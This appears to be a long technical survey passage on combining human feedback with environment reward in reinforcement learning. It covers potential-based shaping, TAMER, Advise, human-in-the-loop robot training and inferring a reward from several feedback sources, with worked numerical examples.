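In the robot's loop, let A, B and C have potentials of 1, 2 and 3, and let the goal have a potential of 0. The bonus is 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8 for moving from A to B and 0.7 for moving from B to C. From C, it is −2.1 for returning to A and −3 for stepping to the goal. The discounted bonuses on the direct route add up to 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.7 − 0.81 × 3 = −1. Those for one lap add up to 0.8 + 0.63 − 0.81 × 2.1 = −0.271, and those for endless laps add up to −0.271 / (1 − 0.9³) = −1.

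| Route from A | Environment reward only | With approval for progress (β = 2) | With the potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct to the goal | 8.1 | 13.5 | 7.1 |
| Looping forever | 0 | 14.0 | −1 |

Doubling the potentials would lower both values in the last column by another point and leave the gap between them at 8.1.

The bonus can still affect how fast the agent learns. Many algorithms keep a Q-value, an estimate of the return, for each action in each state. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares an agent that receives the bonus with one that receives no bonus but whose Q-values in each state s start higher by Φ(s). Given the same experiences, the two agents change their Q-values by the same amounts. They also behave identically if they choose actions by comparing the Q-values within a state, as most agents of this kind do. The potential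 is therefore equivalent to an initial guess, which experience gradually corrects.

The ideal guess is the best return the agent could achieve from each state. Klassen (2016) points out in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that the best achievable return with the bonus is then zero from every state, which makes learning easy. Wiewiora warns that if a poor guess makes the Q-values start too low, the time an agent needs to find the goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions.

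### In what sense the form is necessary

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Any bonus that isn't a difference of potentials changes the best policy in some task, though it can be harmless in others. The owner's approval for progress is not a difference of potentials, yet with β = 1 the direct route beats the loop by 10.81 to 7.01. If the environment gave 5 points for the goal instead of 10, the loop would win by 7.01 to 6.76. A designer therefore has to know something about the environment reward to be sure that this bonus is safe.

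The original proof assumed that the designer knows nothing about how the environment works, so any state might lead to any other. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) showed that the potential form often remains necessary when the designer knows that some moves are impossible. For example, the designer may know that a robot on a grid can't jump between distant squares, but not where the walls are. The result assumes that if a state might lead to either of two next states, the agent might have a separate action for reaching each. It applies only to bonuses that must be safe for every possible environment reward, so it does not rule out using knowledge of the reward, as in the example with β = 1.

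### Why live approval rarely fits

To match the potential in the example, the owner would have to take away 2.1 points when the robot goes back to A and 3 points when it reaches the goal. Few people would penalize a robot for finishing its task. Knox and Stone also found that trainers don't usually balance praise with criticism.

People also tend to judge actions, but the original form of the bonus depends only on states. Even a potential that includes actions can lose the advice. In *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015) describe an expert who wants to encourage the same action in two states and gives it a potential of 1 in both. If the action leads from one state to the other and the agent then repeats it, the bonus for the first action, without discounting, is 1 − 1 = 0.

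Approval also changes over time. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes a 2017 finding by MacGlashan and colleagues that trainers tend to reward improvement over the learner's current ability. An owner might praise a robot's first wobbly stack of plates and ignore the tenth. Bahrpeyma argues that such feedback is better treated as an advantage than as a reward. Trainers can also simply be inconsistent. If the owner praises a step on one lap but forgets to criticise the way back, the bonuses no longer cancel out.

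### Potentials that depend on actions and time

Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan extended the theorem in 2003 to potentials that depend on actions as well as states. The bonus becomes γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a), where a is the current action and a′ the next one. The total bonus is −Φ(s, a), which can differ between actions in the same state, so to recover the best policy for the environment reward, the agent has to add Φ(s, a) back to its Q-values before comparing them.

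In 2012, Devlin and Kudenko allowed the potential to change during training, using a bonus of γΦₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s). A trainer can therefore revise the potential while the agent learns. The terms still cancel as long as the potential used when the agent arrives in a state is also used when it leaves.

This condition matters when designers fade out a bonus, as Knox and Stone did by shrinking β. If a designer multiplies the whole bonus by a weight that drops from 1 to 0 while the robot is at C, the robot keeps the points it got for reaching C and never loses the 2.1 or 3 points for leaving. Bahrpeyma gives a form that avoids this, γwₜ₊₁Φ(s′) − wₜΦ(s), where wₜ is the weight at step t. When the weight falls, this form subtracts the potential the robot has built up.

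### Converting arbitrary advice

Harutyunyan and colleagues combined both extensions so that people could give advice in any form and still keep the guarantee. Their method takes the advice H and learns a second set of estimates, Φ, of the long-run total of −H under the agent's current policy. Once these estimates are accurate, they satisfy

Φ(s, a) = −H(s, a) + γE[Φ(s′, a′)]

where E is the average over what happens next. Rearranging gives E[γΦ(s′, a′)] − Φ(s, a) = H(s, a), so a bonus computed from this potential equals the advice on average. The method starts with Φ at zero everywhere, and Harutyunyan and colleagues concluded that the agent would therefore have nothing to add back when it chose an action.

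The experiment used a 20-by-20 grid with the start in one corner and the goal in the opposite one. The advice gave 1 point for every move right or down. When this advice was added directly to the environment reward, the agent discovered a loop and got worse over 100 episodes. With the converted advice, it learned considerably faster than with no advice.

This result is suspicious because if the bonus equals the advice on average, the agent is again maximising R + H, which the method was supposed to avoid. In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020), Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, found the error in the proof. The bonuses add up to minus the potential at the step where the sum begins, so when an agent chooses an action at step t, its Q-values are shifted by −Φₜ(s, a), the negative of the current potential. The original proof used the initial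 potential, Φ₀, which is zero. As the agent learns Φ, the shift grows by different amounts for different actions and can change which action has the highest Q-value.

The original experiments tested only good advice, so they did not reveal the problem. Behboudian and colleagues used a two-by-two grid in which an expert rewarded moves away from the goal. An agent given the converted advice never settled on the best route, even when it explored more. Adding the current potential back before each choice fixed this, but the corrected agent learned more slowly with good advice than an agent with no advice. Good advice keeps pushing Φ further below zero, so the correction subtracts more from a recommended action than the earlier bonuses added.

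Their alternative, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), doesn't change the reward. It learns Q from the environment reward and Φ from the advice separately, then chooses the action with the highest Q − ξΦ. The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls steadily to zero over a set number of episodes. PIES found the best route despite bad advice and learned faster with good advice, both on the larger grid and in a task of balancing a pole on a cart. However, Behboudian and colleagues chose how fast ξ fell based on the quality of the advice. On the small grid, it reached zero over 5 episodes for bad advice and 50 for good advice. A designer who doesn't know whether the advice is good can't choose the speed this way, although the agent should eventually recover from bad advice at either speed.

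### Potentials from a vision-language model

Recent work avoids some of these difficulties by asking for judgements of states instead of actions. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) gave a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, a description of a goal and had it choose which of two images of a simulated robot arm looked closer to that goal. They fitted a Bradley-Terry model to these choices and used its scores as the potential, after rescaling them to lie between 0 and 0.9, below the 1 point that the environment gave for reaching the goal.

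The judgements were often poor. Across seven tasks, they matched the correct answer between 48% and 75% of the time, while always choosing the first image would have scored 49.5%. On the four tasks from one benchmark, the model chose the second image at least 80% of the time. Yet the potential sped up learning in all five main tasks compared with the environment reward alone, whereas adding the learned scores directly to the reward interfered with learning in three of them. In the two tasks outside the main five, where the judgements were no better than chance, the potential helped slightly.

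In a separate test, Müller and Kudenko replaced the model with a simulated judge whose accuracy they could set. When every judgement was wrong, the agent initially tended to do worse than one without a bonus, but it still learned to earn the environment reward and eventually did better, perhaps because the bonus made it explore more. Judgements that were right at least 60% of the time clearly sped up learning.

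The theorem does not fully explain these results. The method recalculates the bonuses for stored experience whenever the potential changes, so the agent works on a series of slightly different problems. Bahrpeyma notes that each problem has the right optimum, but no theorem covers how learning behaves as the agent moves from one to the next.

### When the person is right and the environment reward is wrong

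The cancellation that protects an agent from bad advice also cancels the effect of good advice. Suppose a cleaning robot earns 1 point from the environment for each load of dust it picks up, and discovers that it can tip the dust out and pick it up again. Its owner assigns a potential of 5 to a clean room and 0 to a dirty one. Ignoring discounting, the robot loses 5 points when it tips the dust out and regains them when it cleans up. The owner's signal adds up to zero over each cycle, but the robot still earns 1 point from the environment, so it keeps tipping the dust out. Raising the clean room's potential to 500 would make no difference in the long run.

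Plain disapproval would work. If the owner takes away 5 points for tipping out the dust and gives nothing for cleaning it up again, each cycle is worth 1 − 5β, so the robot loses reward by repeating the trick once β exceeds 0.2. Because this signal is not a difference of potentials, it can correct the environment reward, but it could also do harm if the owner were mistaken. PIES would not help the owner for long, because the robot could return to its trick once ξ reached zero.

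The potential form therefore suits a designer who trusts the environment reward and wants human feedback only as guidance. Christiano and colleagues trained an Enduro agent to drive level with other cars. If they had kept the game score as the environment reward, the potential form would have been the wrong way to add human feedback, because the best policy would still have been to overtake.

In language model training, the protected reward can itself come from people. *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) adds a learned shaping function to a reward model trained on preferences, and cites potential-based shaping as a way to keep the optimal policy unchanged. If the whole response counts as one action, a potential-based bonus is −Φ(prompt), which is the same for every response and gives the policy no guidance. The bonus can help only if the policy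 receives rewards during the response. In 2024, Chan and colleagues provided such rewards by spreading the reward model's score for a response over its tokens, the pieces of text that the language model generates one at a time. According to Bahrpeyma, they proved that this is equivalent to potential-based shaping. The response that the reward model scores highest therefore stays optimal, even if the reward model has overrated it.

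## Using human feedback to guide which actions are tried

PIES, the method of Behboudian and colleagues, keeps human advice out of the environment reward and uses it only when the agent chooses an action. Knox and Stone tested the same idea ten years earlier in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* (2010). They called human feedback "rich yet flawed" and environment reward "poor yet flawless". The environment reward is flawless only because it defines the best behaviour, and a chess program that receives it only at the end of the game learns little about which move won. A trainer can judge a move straight away by foreseeing its consequences, but trainers also make mistakes, get bored and have low standards.

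### Four ways to combine the two signals

Knox and Stone started with a TAMER agent that a person had already trained. It supplied a model, Ĥ(s, a), of how much the trainer would approve of action a in state s. They tried eight ways of using this model to help a new agent learn from the environment reward, including feeding Ĥ to the agent as an extra input. Four worked well, and Knox and Stone studied these more closely in 2012.

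| Method | Rule | What the human model affects |
|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping | R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + βĤ(s, a) | The reward the agent learns from |
| Q augmentation | Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) + βĤ(s, a) | The choice of action and the updates to Q |
| Action biasing | Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) + βĤ(s, a), only when choosing | The choice of action |
| Control sharing | With probability min(β, 1), take the action with the highest Ĥ | The choice of action |

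In the 2010 experiments, β shrank by 2% after each episode, except in Q augmentation, where it stayed constant.

Suppose a household robot can clear the table one plate at a time or in stacks. From experience it values single plates at 5 and stacks at 6. Its owner is nervous about stacks, so Ĥ is 1 for single plates and −1 for stacks, and β is 2. With action biasing, the robot compares 5 + 2 = 7 with 6 − 2 = 4 and switches to single plates at once. With reward shaping, it switches only after carrying more stacks. If each stack brings a reward of 6 from the environment and −2 from the owner, and each experience moves the robot's estimate a tenth of the way to the total reward, the estimate falls below 5 after seven stacks.

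The methods also differ when the owner is wrong. Action biasing leaves the robot's estimates at 5 and 6, so the robot returns to stacks once β drops below 0.5, which takes 69 episodes if β falls by 2% per episode. Reward shaping moves the estimates towards 7 and 4 while β is still 2, and the robot later has to unlearn them.

Q augmentation can keep β constant for a reason that goes back to potential-based shaping. Sarsa(λ), the learning algorithm in these experiments, adjusts a Q-value according to the difference between what the agent expected and what it then found. With βĤ added to every Q-value, this difference is

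R + γ[Q(s′, a′) + βĤ(s′, a′)] − [Q(s, a) + βĤ(s, a)]

which is the ordinary difference plus γβĤ(s′, a′) − βĤ(s, a). The extra part is the bonus that Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan proposed for potentials that depend on actions, with βĤ as the potential. Adding βĤ back when choosing an action is the correction their method requires. Knox and Stone point out this near-equivalence themselves.

### Results on two tasks

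Knox and Stone tested the four methods on mountain car and on cart pole, in which the agent moves a cart to keep a pole balanced on it. For mountain car, they used models of two different trainers and ran each method at least 40 times for 500 episodes. For cart pole, they used one model, which one of them had trained, and runs of 150 episodes. To succeed fully, a method had to beat both an agent that only followed Ĥ and one that learned only from the environment reward, in total reward over the run and in reward at the end of it.

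Action biasing and control sharing succeeded fully on both tasks. Q augmentation also succeeded fully on cart pole, but earned significantly less reward than either of them. On mountain car, Q augmentation and reward shaping beat the environment-only agent on both measures, and beat the human-only agent at the end of the run. On cart pole, adding reward shaping to learning from the environment made no significant difference, even with the best β Knox and Stone tried.

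Action biasing and control sharing also did best when Knox and Stone compared the methods over a range of values of β. This matters in practice because a designer can rarely test many values with a real person. Knox and Stone concluded that a method did better the more directly it affected the choice of action, and worse the more it altered the updates to Q. Two small tasks and one learning algorithm are thin evidence for a general rule, but their conclusion is plausible because a shaped reward influences exploration only by first distorting the values the agent learns.

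### Letting the trainer return

In these experiments, the person had finished training before the agent began to learn from the environment. A fixed schedule for β makes sense in that case, but not if the trainer may come back later to correct something. For the 2012 version that learns from both signals at once, Knox and Stone made β depend on how recently the trainer had been active in similar situations:

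β = c(e · f) / ‖f‖₁

Here f is a list of numbers between 0 and 1 that describe the current state and action, ‖f‖₁ is their sum, and c is the largest influence allowed. The list e contains a trace for each number in f. While the trainer is active, each trace rises by 0.2 times the corresponding number in f, up to a maximum of 1. Otherwise, every trace shrinks by a constant factor at each step.

Suppose the household robot describes its position with two numbers, which are 0.9 and 0.1 in the kitchen and 0.1 and 0.9 in the hall. After five steps of training in the kitchen, the traces are 0.9 and 0.1. With c = 2, β is 2 × (0.81 + 0.01) = 1.64 in the kitchen and 2 × (0.09 + 0.09) = 0.36 in the hall. If the owner then leaves and the traces shrink by 1% per step, β in the kitchen falls to 0.6 after 100 steps.

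Knox and Stone tested this rule with action biasing and control sharing. The trainer started either at the beginning or after the agent had learned alone for 20 episodes of mountain car or 25 of cart pole. Every combination did better than learning from the environment alone. The smallest improvement came from control sharing with late training on cart pole, which still earned almost twice as much reward. However, there were only three runs per condition, too few for statistical significance. The trainer was also one of the authors, who probably trained the agent better than most users would because they knew how the algorithm responds to each button press. Control sharing may also be harder for ordinary users, because the agent switches abruptly between two policies and the trainer sees an erratic mixture of good and bad actions.

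### Treating a label as evidence about the best action

Action biasing still needs a β to convert approval into points. *Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) proposed an algorithm called Advise that does not make this conversion. The trainer labels actions "right" or "wrong", and Advise treats each label as evidence about whether the action was the best one available.

It assumes that each label is correct with probability C. If an action has r "right" labels and w "wrong" ones, the probability of getting those labels is Cʳ(1 − C)ʷ if the action is the best one and (1 − C)ʳCʷ if it isn't. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives

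P(best) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

where Δ = r − w. Twelve "right" labels and ten "wrong" ones therefore count the same as two "right" labels alone.

The agent also uses the environment reward to estimate how likely each action is to be the best. It keeps a probability distribution over each action's Q-value instead of a single estimate, draws many samples from these distributions, and counts how often each action has the highest value. Advise multiplies the resulting probability for each action by the one estimated from human feedback, then rescales the products so they add up to 1.

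Suppose C = 0.8 and the owner has labeled single plates "right" twice and never "wrong". The formula gives single plates 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94. If exactly one of the two options is best, stacks get 0.06. Based on its own experience, the robot gives single plates 0.3 and stacks 0.7. Multiplying the two values for each option gives about 0.282 for single plates and 0.041 for stacks, so the robot carries single plates with a probability of 0.282 / 0.323, or about 0.87.

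The owner's influence fades here without a preset schedule. If the robot later estimates from experience a 99.9% probability that stacks are better, the same two labels give single plates a probability of only 1.6%.

Griffith and colleagues compared Advise with three of Knox and Stone's methods on small versions of the video games Pac-Man and Frogger. The teacher was a program that knew the best action in every state, so they could vary how often it gave labels and how often the labels were correct. Their table shows the total reward over 300 episodes relative to an agent without feedback, so a negative number means the feedback made learning worse.

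| Labels | Game | Action biasing | Control sharing | Reward shaping | Advise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every action, all correct | Pac-Man | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| | Frogger | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.45 |
| Every action, 55% correct | Pac-Man | −0.33 | −2.87 | −0.47 | −0.01 |
| | Frogger | 0.05 | −0.32 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| 10% of actions, all correct | Pac-Man | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
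| | Frogger | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| 50% of actions, 80% correct | Pac-Man | 0.25 | −0.18 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| | Frogger | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.22 |

Two headings in the original table appear to be above the wrong settings. "Reduced Consistency" is above the settings that the text gives for infrequent labels, and "Reduced Frequency" is above the settings for unreliable labels. The text attributes the worst Pac-Man results to unreliable labels, so the headings are probably right and the settings swapped. The version here follows that reading.

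Advise had the highest score in six of the eight rows. The comparison favoured it, though, because Griffith and colleagues gave it the true value of C but left the other methods at settings tuned for perfect labels. When they varied how many points a label was worth in action biasing, the best value for labels that were 55% correct was zero, which means ignoring the teacher. Some of Advise's advantage may therefore come from being given the teacher's true reliability. A test on a larger Frogger grid is better evidence for the method itself. Advise still helped there, while the other three methods, with unchanged settings, had almost no effect because the teacher's influence faded too quickly for a task that takes longer to learn.

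### Unknown accuracy and repeated mistakes

With a real person, nobody knows C exactly. Griffith and colleagues tested the effect of assuming a wrong value, using labels that were 80% correct. With C set to 0.55, Advise learned hardly any faster than an agent without feedback. In the plates example, the same setting would give a probability of only 0.60 from the two labels, and the robot would still choose stacks 61% of the time.

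Assuming that the labels were 100% accurate sped up learning in both games. But this assumption is risky because a single "wrong" label that no "right" label cancels rules an action out completely, whatever the agent has learned about it. If labels are rare, a mistaken one may go uncancelled for a long time. Griffith and colleagues recommend an estimate of accuracy as little above the true value as possible.

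The formula also treats every label as independent, which is a stronger assumption. Suppose the owner wrongly believes that single plates are better and says so ten times. With C = 0.8, the formula gives odds of 4¹⁰, or more than a million to one, in favour of single plates. Even a robot that was 99% sure of the opposite would switch to single plates. If the ten labels all express one belief, they provide about as much evidence as one label, which gives odds of four to one, and the robot should stick with stacks. The simulated teacher made its errors at random, so the experiments could not reveal this problem.

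Multiplying the two policies also assumes that the person's mistakes are independent of the agent's. This may fail if the trainer judges actions by their outcomes. When a risky dash through traffic in Frogger happens to succeed, it raises the agent's estimate of that action and may also earn a "right" label, in which case Advise counts the same luck twice. The agent's own probabilities can also be wrong. Griffith and colleagues found that their learning algorithm became confident too quickly, so they adjusted its exploration by hand.

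In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (2015), Cederborg, Grover and colleagues tried the method with 26 people. The participants watched videos of Pac-Man and pressed one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. The researchers then trained agents with these labels, assuming C = 0.7 for everyone, and measured the agents' average score over 1,000 games.

| Source of labels | First board | Second board |
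|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated teacher | 444 | 372 |
| People, with no instructions about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence would count as approval | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence would count as criticism | 459 | 410 |

Cederborg and colleagues had expected the simulated teacher to outperform people. But it marked every departure from a single winning strategy as wrong, whereas people approved of several good strategies. Griffith and colleagues had avoided this problem by changing the game so that each state had only one best action. Where there were several, they subtracted 10 points from all but one.

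These results suggest that the method can work with a rough guess at C in a simple game. They do not settle whether repeated mistakes are a problem. Cederborg and colleagues note in a footnote that someone who misjudges an action once may well misjudge it again. The instructions mattered about as much as whether the teacher was a person or a program. People who expected the agent to treat silence as approval gave labels hardly more useful than the simulated teacher's.

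### Neural networks and late feedback

Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018), in *DQN-TAMER*, carried action biasing over to neural networks. One network learns Q from the environment reward and another learns H from human feedback. The agent takes the action with the highest

α_q Q(s, a) + α_h H(s, a)

Both weights start at 1, and α_h is multiplied by 0.9999 at every step, so it falls to about 0.37 after 10,000 steps and 0.01 after 46,000.

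Arakawa and colleagues tested DQN-TAMER on a small maze and on a game in which a taxi collects a passenger. A program gave feedback on whether each move reduced the distance to the goal, usually one step late. Adding feedback to the reward helped when the feedback was immediate but not when it was delayed, presumably because feedback on one move was credited to the next. DQN-TAMER kept its advantage despite the delay and continued to improve after the feedback stopped, while an agent that learned from feedback alone got stuck.

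DQN-TAMER spreads each piece of feedback over several recent moves, and the reward-shaping agent had no such mechanism. Some of the difference between them under delayed feedback may therefore come from how they handle delay, rather than from using feedback to choose actions. In a demonstration with a real person, a small robot car also learned to get through a maze from its user's facial expressions, although the software that read them confused approval and disapproval about 15% of the time.

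### People who take over the controls

Recent robot systems let a person guide exploration more directly, by taking over the robot for a few moments. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known example, HIL-SERL, and its use on tasks such as plugging memory cards into a computer. A classifier uses camera images to give a reward of 1 if the task is complete and 0 otherwise. An operator watches the robot practise and can take over at any time with a hand-held controller. This resembles control sharing, except that the person decides when to take control.

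The robot learns from the operator's actions as it does from its own, based on whether they led to success. The operator's actions go into two stores of experience, one for demonstrations and one for everything that happens in training, while the robot's go only into the second. Each training batch takes half its data from each store, so the operator's actions have more weight in training than their share of the experience.

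HIL-SERL reached a 100% success rate on every task, in most cases after 1 to 2.5 hours of training. Policies trained to imitate people averaged 49.7%, though on most tasks they received a comparable number of corrections. HIL-SERL was also faster, averaging 5.4 seconds per attempt compared with 9.6 for the imitation policies. Luo and colleagues also tested three of the tasks without the human help.

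| Training | Inserting a memory card | Assembling a car dashboard | Flipping an object in a pan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success reward only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Success reward and 200 demonstrations | 48% | 0% | 100% |
| Full system | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The success reward wasn't enough on its own, because a robot that moves at random almost never assembles a dashboard and so never finds out what earns the reward. Demonstrations were enough for flipping, a task in which Luo and colleagues considered interventions impractical. In the other two tasks, the robot succeeded because of the operator's corrections. The operator stepped in less as training went on, and eventually not at all.

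The classifier still defines success, so interventions can't make up for its errors. Luo and colleagues trained it on about 200 images of success and 1,000 of failure, and it was usually more than 95% accurate. If it counted a half-inserted card as a success, the robot could learn to stop there, no matter how often the operator had shown it how to finish.

In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at the robotics company Physical Intelligence used the same two ingredients on a larger scale. Their policy is a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and written instructions into movements. Each attempt at a task is labeled a success or failure, and experts sometimes take over to correct mistakes. A second model predicts how long the robot still needs to finish, and the policy learns which actions improved on that prediction. On some of the hardest tasks, this training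 more than doubled the number of tasks completed in a given time and roughly halved the failures. One robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours straight. These results reflect both the corrections and the robot's own practice, so they don't show how much the corrections contributed.

### How far to trust a correction

Operators are not equally good at everything. Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, found that people made similar movements when picking up a decorative knot but varied much more in states that required precision. Their method, SiLRI, therefore limits how far the policy may move from the average human action in each state:

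|π(s) − μ(s)| ≤ κσ(s)

Here π(s) is the robot's action, μ(s) the average human action, σ(s) the spread of the human actions, and κ a constant. The robot has to stay close to the average human action where people act alike, and relies more on what it has learned from the success reward where their actions vary. SiLRI reached a 90% success rate in at most half the time HIL-SERL needed.

*BEE* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to each direction of movement separately. When people corrected a robot arm that was plugging in a phone charger, the spread of their corrections differed by a factor of about three between joints. BEE divides the robot's deviation from the predicted correction by this spread and squares the result. If the spread is 0.05 for one joint and 0.15 for another, a deviation of 0.1 counts as 4 for the first and 0.44 for the second.

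The baseline for BEE was RLT, an earlier method that uses corrections regardless of how consistent they are. Both methods started from the same vision-language-action model and about 20 episodes of corrections collected beforehand. Each then had 70 practice episodes for each real task and 25 for the simulated one.

| Task | Success before practice | Success with RLT | Success with BEE | Human control with RLT | Human control with BEE |
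|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plugging in a phone charger | 90.0% | 58.3% | 100.0% | 22.5% | 12.2% |
| Hanging up a snack packet | 0.0% | 21.7% | 85.0% | 62.1% | 17.0% |
| Aligning a cloth | 36.7% | 73.3% | 90.0% | 85.3% | 65.3% |
| Placing a bowl (simulated) | 28.3% | 76.7% | 90.0% | 26.2% | 27.4% |

A version of BEE that imitated the raw corrections did much worse at hanging up the snack packet, which supports treating corrections as guidance of varying quality. But both SiLRI and BEE measure how consistent people are, not how often they are right. An operator who makes the same mistake every time would look highly reliable, as ten repetitions of one false belief do in Advise.

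Interventions can also lead the robot to overestimate its own abilities. Suppose the robot tilts a memory card badly, and the operator takes over and completes the insertion. The reward for success then raises the robot's estimate of the tilted position's value, although the robot could not have recovered from it alone. Luo and colleagues warn that long interventions that end in success can cause such overestimates and make training unstable, especially early on, so they recommend short, specific corrections. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) argues that existing methods assign credit wrongly in successful attempts that include interventions, because they treat all the steps alike.

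### Deciding when to step in

Having an operator watch the whole training run is expensive. In *UniIntervene++*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) give most of this job to a second learning system, which chooses whether to let the policy act, steer the robot back towards a demonstrated path, or run a program written around the structure of the task. This system's reward is the task reward minus penalties for using help and for taking a long time.

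A system like this could keep relying on help because it never tests whether the policy has improved. Lin and colleagues therefore reserve periods in which the policy must act alone, and they lengthen these periods if it makes enough progress. Their method reduces help based on how well the robot performs alone, while Knox and Stone's rule reduces human influence as time passes without feedback.

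On five real tasks, including inserting a USB plug and folding a towel, the system succeeded 89.67% of the time, with a person in control for 0.77% of training. HIL-SERL succeeded 83.67% of the time, with a person in control for 54.03%. Much of the human work has moved from training to preparation, which the 0.77% does not include. The path correction needs a demonstration, and the program needs knowledge of the task.

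Other methods use the timing of a person's interventions as a reward signal. Lin and colleagues describe an earlier method, RLIF, that gives the robot a negative reward whenever an intervention begins. *Res-HIL* (2026) also uses the timing of interventions to shape the reward, and uses the human's actions to train a policy that corrects a fixed one. To give the timing signal, the operator only has to notice that something is going wrong, without knowing the best way to fix it. However, the operator's judgement then becomes part of what the robot maximises, as in reward shaping. A nervous operator who stops every fast movement would teach the robot to move slowly, even if the fast movements would have succeeded.

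## Treating several sources as evidence about one objective

When an operator stops a robot, the designer can count the interruption as a penalty. Alternatively, the robot can treat the interruption as evidence about the operator's hidden reward function, along with comparisons and even a hand-written task reward.

### Feedback as a choice

Jeon and colleagues model each piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options. The designer specifies which robot behaviour each option stands for. The probability that a person chooses option c is then

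P(c | r) = exp(β r(c)) / Σ exp(β r(c′))

Here r(c) is the hidden reward of the behaviour that c stands for, the sum runs over all the options, and β now measures how reliable the source is. The person chooses at random when β = 0 and almost always picks the best option when β is very large. If the options are two clips and β is 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula.

Other kinds of feedback take more work to fit into this form. A person who switches the robot off chooses its path so far followed by standing still over the path it would have completed if they had done nothing. The robot can infer that its plan was probably worse than standing still. A demonstration is a choice from all the paths the person could have shown. Punishment is a preference for what the person had expected over what the robot did, because people tend to judge robots relative to their expectations.

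Nobody observes these implicit sets of options, so the designer may get them wrong. If the owner switched the robot off to take a phone call, the robot would draw a false conclusion about its path.

If the pieces of feedback are independent once the reward is given, their probabilities multiply. Suppose a household robot thinks it equally likely that its owner cares most about speed or most about avoiding damage. The owner compares two clips and picks the faster one, which has a probability of 0.8 if speed matters most and 0.2 if avoiding damage does. Later the owner grabs the robot's arm to slow it down, which has probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9. The probability that speed matters most is now

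0.8 × 0.1 / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) ≈ 0.31

The robot leans towards avoiding damage, though less firmly than it would have after the correction alone. Nobody had to decide how many points a correction is worth relative to a comparison, but the values of β have much the same effect. Halving β for the correction changes its probabilities from 0.1 and 0.9 to 0.25 and 0.75, and the robot then gives speed a probability of 0.57. But β, unlike a weight in a sum, describes how consistently a person chooses, so data can help to estimate it.

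Several sources help most when each rules out reward functions that the others can't. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that combining two such sources leaves less ambiguity than either alone. It also finds that most kinds of data from the same environment fail to distinguish many of the same reward functions. The robot might therefore learn more from watching the owner in a second home than from a new type of feedback in the first.

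### Reading a written reward as evidence

A hand-written reward function fits the same scheme, with the designer choosing from all the functions they could have written. In inverse reward design, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a function is more probable the better the behaviour it produces in the environment where the designer tested it:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true return of the resulting behaviour)

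In one approximation, the robot works out how it would behave in the test environment with the reward its designer wrote, then learns as if it had watched β demonstrations of that behaviour. β is larger when the designer is more trusted.

If a designer tests a reward function only on ground without lava, the function leaves the value of lava uncertain. Suppose the robot considers values of −10, 0 and 10 equally likely. Their average is 0, so a robot that maximises expected reward would drive across lava to save a few steps. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had their robot plan for the worst case, in which lava has a value of −10. In simple grid worlds, this robot reliably avoided lava that the designer had forgotten to penalise. In another test, two sensors that had always agreed during design later disagreed about some squares, and the robot went to a target on which both agreed.

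The method did less well when a classifier first labelled each square as grass, dirt or target, since the classifier could mistake lava for a target. A robot that plans for the worst case will also avoid anything unfamiliar, whether it is lava or a pot of gold, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that robots would need to ask the designer follow-up questions.

Human feedback can settle some of the questions that a written reward leaves open. Suppose the robot that tips out dust to collect it again had no way to do so during testing. Its reward of 1 point per load would then be consistent with a designer who wants a clean room and with one who wants dust collected for its own sake. If the two explanations start out equally likely, a single comparison in which a person prefers the clean room can raise the first to 80%, assuming that this choice has a probability of 0.8 under the first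 explanation and 0.2 under the second. Feedback added through potential-based shaping could not have made this correction, because such shaping leaves the optimal policies of the written reward unchanged. Jeon and colleagues tested a similar combination, in which a robot learned from a written reward, a physical correction to its path and comparisons.

### When one of the models is wrong

Multiplying probabilities gives the right answer only if the model of each source is right. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) describes Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but almost always eats cake. She may have said toast to impress her friends, or she may want to eat healthily and give in to temptation. A program that learns from her words could be confident that she wants toast while another that learns from her choices is confident that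 she wants cake, and at least one of them would be wrong.

Suppose pasta is also on the menu and the three dishes start out equally likely. Alice's words alone give toast a probability of 0.9, pasta 0.099 and cake 0.001. Her past choices give the same numbers with toast and cake swapped. Multiplying the two probabilities for each dish and rescaling gives pasta about 84%, although each source alone gave it less than 10%. This would be correct if each source really had almost ruled out the dish the other made most likely. It is more likely that one of the two models was wrong.

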